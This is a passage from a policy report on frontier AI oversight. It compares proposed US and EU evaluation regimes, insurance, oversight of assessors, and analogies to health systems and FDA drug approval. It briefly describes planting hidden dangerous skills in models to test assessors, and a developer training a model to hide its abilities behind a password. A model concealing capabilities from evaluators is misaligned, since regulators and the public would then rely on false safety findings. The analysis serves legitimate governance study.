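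Under the July bill, developers would still have chosen their own assessors, hiring from the IVOs that the Commerce Department had licensed. An earlier draft, released in June, would have made IVOs immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model would therefore have faced little legal risk.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Schiff had rejected industry self-policing in October because there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models'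 unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, points out that a rule against releasing untested models is effective only to the extent that the government's testing center can keep up with releases. If five developers each release a model every two months, the center has 30 models a year to test. A team that needs ten weeks for a thorough test can do about five a year, so the center would need six such teams. With fewer, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

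The institute also questions the need for a private market when there are only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent. The small number of customers is a serious problem for IVOs. Five IVOs competing for five developers would average one client each, and an IVO that failed its only client's model could go out of business.

All three proposals would put the regulator in a department that promotes American business and holds the government's shares in Intel. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and an under secretary would have licensed the IVOs. An official could use either power leniently to help a developer, or threaten a developer they disliked with suspension.

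The July bill had one useful protection against this. It let both state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general do not answer to the commerce secretary and could act when the federal government would not. Congress could go further by creating a commission outside the Commerce Department whose members the president could not easily dismiss.

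Moving testing to another department might only replace one conflict of interest with another. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for the Energy Department to run mandatory tests before release. The department has nuclear weapons laboratories and the experts who work in them, but it also promotes new technology, for example through its test reactor program.

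The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. President Trump could also veto a bill, and Democrats could not override him without Republican votes.

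### The EU's rule on external evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer than any American law to requiring outsiders to test models before release. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code. It can also skip them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

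Both exceptions are sensible. Testing every small update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a rule that nobody could meet would stop every release. But the company first judges whether either exception applies. It can also make a search for an evaluator more likely to fail by offering a low fee, a short deadline or strict limits on publication. Few people could then say for certain whether it had really tried to find one.

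The EU's advantage is in enforcement, because the AI Office can legally demand the records of a search. But the code binds only companies that sign it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but not to use outside evaluators, so a company that has not signed, such as Meta, can try to show that its own testing is enough.

### Liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing paid verifiers with liability insurance, which every frontier developer would have to buy to cover harm to other people. An insurer would examine the company before setting a price. If it underestimated the risk, it would have to pay victims with its own money, whereas a verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose only some reputation.

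This argument is strong for accidents that an insurer can afford. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It saves the insurer $5 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer can offer a premium discount larger than the cost of the safeguard. That gives the developer a reason to install it.

The argument fails for losses much larger than the policy. Suppose another safeguard costs $30 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. It prevents $50 million a year in expected damage, so it is worth having. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $500,000 a year, and the insurer has no reason to insist on it. The policy would have to cover $60 billion before the insurer's saving matched the safeguard's cost.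 Insurers would therefore give too little weight to the largest losses, as developers do, because developers also cannot lose more than they have.

Several insurers could share a larger policy, or the government could promise to cover losses above a certain amount. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does something similar for nuclear power. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and it limits their liability. Pooling increases how much insurers stand to lose, but others still bear the worst losses. Congress also gave American reactors a safety regulator rather than relying on insurers to regulate them.

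An insurer also has little reason to tell the public what it finds. If it discovers that a model is dangerous, it can raise the premium or cancel the policy without publicly explaining why. Publishing the finding might help victims win claims that the insurer would have to pay.

Insurance also depends on courts holding developers responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but that most of the work lies in turning this principle into a workable legal standard. Ball's protection for certified developers would remove their need to insure against misuse, since they could not be sued over it.

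### Overseeing the assessors

Someone has to notice when assessors do a bad job, regardless of who hires them. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both favor separate oversight of assessors. In Kalkar et al.'s plan, the body that decides which assessors qualify would also check the quality of their work, but it would never assess AI systems itself. If it did, it would have to judge its own work or that of its competitors, as a health ministry does when it accredits its own hospitals.

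The overseer would review some assessments at random, along with those where an error could do the most damage and those that drew credible complaints. If an assessor's conclusions lacked support, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An assessor that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its license. Each license would cover only certain kinds of work, so a firm that was good at assessing classroom tutors could not automatically start assessing cyberweapons.

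Kalkar and colleagues also want to test the assessors, if possible by mixing trial cases into their ordinary work without telling them. For example, an examiner might train a hidden dangerous skill into a model and see whether the assessor finds it. The examiner would know the correct answer, which is usually unknown in tests of new frontier models.

The June draft of the federal bill broke the rule that an overseer should not do assessments itself. It would have had the Commerce Department's testing center both license the private verifiers and test models. Combining the roles has practical appeal because people who test models every week are better at recognizing poor tests. An overseer that never runs tests may lose its skill or have to rely on the assessors' expertise. The hiring pool is also small, and many of the people in it know AI company staff socially and hold similar views about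 which risks matter.

The plan also needs many institutions besides the assessors and their overseer: a fund administrator, an authority to settle disputes over access, a body to certify individual evaluators, another to write standards, and institutions to check that the tests measure what they should. Kalkar and colleagues designed it for the whole economy, including employers that use AI to screen job applicants. For five frontier developers alone, a single overseer with a panel of outside experts could probably do most of these jobs.

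### A failed biosecurity test, one week before release

Suppose an Illinois developer called Company A plans to release a model on March 1, 2028. On February 23 its own staff find that the model gives novices real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Fixing the problem would take a month and cost $50 million in lost sales.

At first, only the company knows that its model has failed a test. Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a failed test does not count as one because nobody has been hurt. If the company releases the model anyway, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. It may redact details for public safety, but it may not make materially false statements about the risk. The auditor might not see the full records until the next yearly audit. If that audit ended in December, the public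 could wait until January 2029 for the auditor's report.

Only the company can stop the release under the Illinois act. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework, but $1 million is much less than the $50 million cost of a delay. The company could also change the framework on February 28 to allow the release, and would have 30 days to publish and explain the new version. A worried employee can go to the attorney general, and the act forbids retaliation, but it doesn't give the attorney general power to hold the model back. If the company also sells in Europe, the AI Office could intervene there.

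The company gains most from silence about problems with its system, at least until something goes wrong. Employees who own shares gain too. The auditor has no part in the decision to release the system, but it has an incentive to leave problems out of its report to keep the company as a client.

Now suppose Company B works under a law that, like the MONITOR Act, combines a pooled fund for assessors with required approval before release. An assessor assigned by the fund finds the same fault on the same day. The company and the overseer both get the full report, and the regulator gets it because the company has to take corrective action. The company can still decide to delay the release, but if it wants to go ahead, the regulator can refuse approval.

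Company B may sincerely think the test was wrong. It can dispute the finding and have a second group of experts examine the evidence, but this will almost certainly take more than a week. Under an approval rule, the model stays off the market during the dispute. If the regulator instead had to win the dispute before it could block a release, the model would be on the market before the dispute was settled. The approval rule is safer, but if the test was wrong, Company B has lost $50 million and its customers have waited unnecessarily for a useful product.

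Company B still benefits if the findings stay hidden, but it no longer controls who receives them. The assessor gets the same fee whatever it reports, and it could lose its license if a repeat test showed that it had hidden a finding. The regulator is now the weak point, because if it belongs to a department that wants American companies to release models quickly, its officials might approve the model with a vague promise of later fixes. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement of the result of every assessment, which would make such an approval harder to give quietly.

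The second design also works only if the assessor finds the fault. If Company B's staff had found it first and kept the result in their own files, an assessor without access to them might have missed it. Company B would then be in much the same position as Company A, with a government approval to show its customers.

### The five questions compared

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who assesses | Who enforces |
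|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write rules | Developer | Developer | Private regulator | Private regulator, under government license |
| Ball's opt-in certification | Competing private bodies, with government authorization | Developer | Presumably the developer | Private body | Private body, by withholding certification and so legal protection |
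| California SB 813 | IVOs propose methods; the state sets criteria for IVOs | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | IVO | Nobody; an audit is evidence in court |
| Illinois act | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer | Developer | Auditor, for compliance only | State attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | IVO, with state approval | Developer, if it wants one | No rule | IVO | IVO can suspend verification; the state can remove the IVO |
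| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer writes a framework; IVO judges it | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | IVO and a separate auditor | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department regulator | Government | Presumably the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department regulator; courts, through liability |
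| EU code of practice | Code, with Commission approval | Developer | Developer | Developer and external evaluators, with exceptions | AI Office |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, through its terms | Developer chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer, through price and refusal; courts |
| Pooled fund with approval before release | Standards body and regulator | Fund administrator | Developers, through the fund | Assigned assessor | Regulator |

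## How well the health-system split fits frontier AI

Debates about AI oversight that draw on health care mostly focus on drug approval. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is about what AI regulators can learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No published work appears to have applied the theory of stewardship, financing and provision to frontier AI function by function.

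A slide deck from Development Asia (2026) lists the different aims of developers, regulators, purchasers and hospitals, but it concerns AI used inside health care. An essay for Aspen Digital by Diego Burga, a health policy student, is closer to this section's topic because it compares public health systems with "public AI". *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provision and govern. Those three jobs correspond closely to financing, provision and stewardship, but the proposal combines them. Burga likewise wants the government to be regulator, investor and builder.

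Burga's example does little to support that combination. Dutch and American patients both choose among mainly private insurers, but the Dutch system is more tightly regulated and has a yearly cap on health spending. By Burga's figures, the Dutch pay less than half of what Americans do and live five years longer. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests at most that a government can steer private companies without running one itself.

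The mapping below is therefore a new extension of the theory, and no study has tested it.

| In a health system | Nearest match in frontier AI | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry as steward | AI regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Good, where a country has one |
| Insurer or public purchaser | Investors and public funders | Poor: they pay for growth, not for a safe service to a population |
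| Hospitals and clinics | Developers | Fair: both run the service, but a developer sells the same model worldwide |
| Training, equipment and research | Computing power, chips, universities, skilled staff | Fair: private companies control much of the supply |
| Patients | Users, and anyone else a model affects | Poor: many people at risk never chose the product |

A medical school trains doctors who may later work for a hospital, an insurer or an inspectorate. AI companies have much more control over their field's trained people and computing power. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

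An independent assessor has to compete with developers for those graduates. It may also have to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI products that also need oversight. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls this an infrastructure conflict of interest. A government that wants independent assessment may therefore have to pay for computers and training people as well as the tests.

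### No buyer that can refuse for everyone

The comparison with health systems fails most clearly at the purchaser. A health purchaser can stop paying a bad hospital and send its patients elsewhere. An investor fills the purchaser's role for an AI company, but has no comparable group to protect and earns more when the company sells more.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions at stake in frontier AI. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money in a disaster that hurt the whole economy, so it has some reason to oppose a reckless release. But selling its shares in the developer would not take the model off the market.

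Governments buy AI mostly for their own use. Suppose a government spends $500 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is $50 billion. If the government doesn't renew the contract, the developer loses 1 percent of its revenue and can still sell the model to everyone else. Public buyers also may not control what they buy. A review in Jotwell describes Sanchez-Graells's argument that the supplier ends up deciding what a contract's requirements mean in practice, using industry standards or its own preferences. Sanchez-Graells therefore wants an independent regulator for the public sector's use of AI.

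In medicine, doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug, and insurers can decline to cover it. The AI Now Institute considers them an important second line of defense when the FDA has not been strict enough. Businesses could similarly decline to buy AI models with faults that affect them, but they have much less reason to pay to protect other people.

### Four differences and which way they push

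Under structured pluralism, health ministries were to give up hospitals they already ran. Private companies developed frontier AI, so most governments have no comparable operations to give up. This makes separation easier than it was in health care, because declining to buy shares in a developer is easier than handing over a hospital. However, a regulator that starts out separate may still be drawn into the industry through shareholdings, subsidies or reliance on developers' goodwill.

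It also means separation alone achieves less. Afghanistan's health ministry did not run the country's for-profit clinics, but for years it had little capacity to regulate them. *Government stewardship of the for-profit private health sector in Afghanistan* attributes this to officials' negative views of private providers, a lack of policies and money, and the absence of provider organizations the ministry could deal with.

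American reviews of AI models before release show how a steward might be drawn into favoring well-connected companies. De Mooy wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026) that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines, and that the White House planned to keep its framework secret. Without published criteria, decisions depend on officials' discretion, which gives an advantage to companies with good relationships in government. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggered a review but kept its methods classified.

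Another difference is who gets hurt. An unsafe maternity ward harms its own patients, and a purchaser acting for them has reason to object. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims may never have used it. Hone and colleagues explain that markets work efficiently only when third parties are not affected in this way, and give infectious disease as an example in health care where they are. So epidemic control is a better comparison for catastrophic AI risk than hospital care is. Londoño and Frenk left epidemic control with the ministry, even though they wanted hospitals to compete.

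Frontier AI can harm people who will never be the developer's customers, and the developer gains little by protecting them. This is a reason for a stronger steward and for less reliance on buyers or competition. It also limits what AI policy can learn from England's 2006 reform, under which hospitals competed for the patients they treated.

A health ministry can hire a surgeon from one hospital to inspect another, but Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. This is a reason to let developers run many of the tests, but a regulator that learns everything from five companies may come to see risks as they do. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that relying too much on self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

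The gap in expertise can narrow. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the FDA built up its skills over time by dealing with companies as they sought approval. A mistaken refusal by an AI regulator also tends to do less harm than one by a health ministry, because users can usually keep using the previous model, whereas women have nowhere to go if their town's only maternity ward closes. The exception is when people urgently need the new model, for instance to repair software before attackers exploit it.

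The last difference concerns assessment, which health theory makes part of stewardship. Hospitals routinely produce much of the evidence, such as records of deaths, which researchers can compare, as they did in England. An AI assessor often has to invent a test for a harm that has never happened, then search thoroughly enough to make a negative result believable. A steward that also wants the industry to grow could underfund this work or withhold the results.

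Assessors of frontier AI need their own budget and the right to publish their findings. They may not need to work in a separate agency, because the regulator also has to act on those findings.

### Drug approval as a closer model

Drug approval avoids the problem of having no purchaser because a public agency can refuse a product on everyone's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in May 2026 that AI models might have to be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug". The June executive order instead made review voluntary.

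American drug approval began with a failure of self-assessment. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine after its own laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In 1962 Congress also required them to show that the drug worked.

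A company must apply before it tests a drug on people. AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains that the application includes the study design, results from animals, the lead investigator's qualifications and an ethics board's approval. The company then carries out the assessment by running the trials, while the FDA, a public agency, interprets the results, decides whether the drug may go on sale and enforces that decision.

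This division uses the maker's expertise without letting the maker decide. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot sell the drug until it produces convincing evidence. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with fines, which large technology companies can treat as a routine expense. The institute adds that companies did much of the research into how drugs work because they needed it for approval.

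Drug makers still have a lot of influence over the evidence used to approve their drugs, as the studies of sponsored trials found. The FDA also has ties to industry. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation.

### What AI lacks for drug-style approval

*Certified Safe* outlines a possible approval scheme for frontier AI, based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to train any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The model could go on sale only after passing them all.

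The regulator would first need to know that the model it approved was the one on sale. A drug has a fixed composition, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that AI systems can change through updates, retraining or a new setting. A dishonest developer could also swap in a different model after approval, or train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password.

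Frontier AI also has no agreed set of trials. Aircraft regulators have thousands of detailed requirements, backed by decades of experience with accidents. For commercial space launches, they can require the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to stay below 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, and any list of requirements might omit a danger nobody has thought of.

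Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is an exception, because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. This is a good argument for starting with cybersecurity, but a test is conclusive only if the model succeeds. A model that fails might have succeeded with more computing power, as the British institute's tests of simulated cyberattacks showed.

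Drugs also have a defined use. The FDA can weigh a cancer drug's side effects against its benefits to cancer patients, but a frontier model might write poetry for one customer and control machinery for another. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical report's warning that such versatility makes "intended use" harder to apply even to medical devices. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules work best for particular applications. For the underlying models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

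The FDA is struggling with these problems itself. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It is exploring whether to evaluate devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, first by testing knowledge and safe behavior, then by reviewing evidence from real or realistic cases. It may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards.

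Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper does not explain how a company should set the pass mark for a product whose answers vary. Lenz also says that, in practice, the FDA has been reluctant to accept less certainty early on in exchange for more monitoring later. That exchange could work for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor medical advice, because reviewers can find and correct the errors, but it would be a bad one for catastrophic risks, which monitoring might detect too late.

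An approval requirement does not guarantee good evidence either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and 3 had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices, such as those that only measure features of a scan, may not need such a trial. But Lunde partly blames rules that let a company rely on its device's similarity to an earlier one. The EU's code of practice has a similar exception for AI models that are as safe as an earlier model.

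The Cato Institute (2026) considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed for a technology that changes as fast as AI. It also objects that the current American system has no clear public standard for what makes a model safe. Publishing such a standard would help whether or not approval became mandatory.

### Lessons that carry over

The lessons that still apply despite these differences come from theory and the experience of a few countries, so they are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how much separation would help.

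- A regulator should not own the companies it regulates. This is structured pluralism's argument about ministries and hospitals, and Colombia's stake in its largest insurer shows how the conflict can return after a reform.
- Separation needs a capable steward, which both Lebanon and Afghanistan lacked.
- Buyers cannot replace assessors. English purchasers in the 1990s and many Colombian insurers were poor judges of quality.
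- Separate bodies need clear authority and a duty to share information. The disputes between Iran's health ministry and its insurers concerned both.
- A maker can run trials if someone else judges them and can keep the product off the market. This comes from American drug approval, and it applies to AI only where the tests are reliable and the regulator can confirm which model the developer tested. Given the bias in sponsored drug trials, outsiders should repeat the most important tests.
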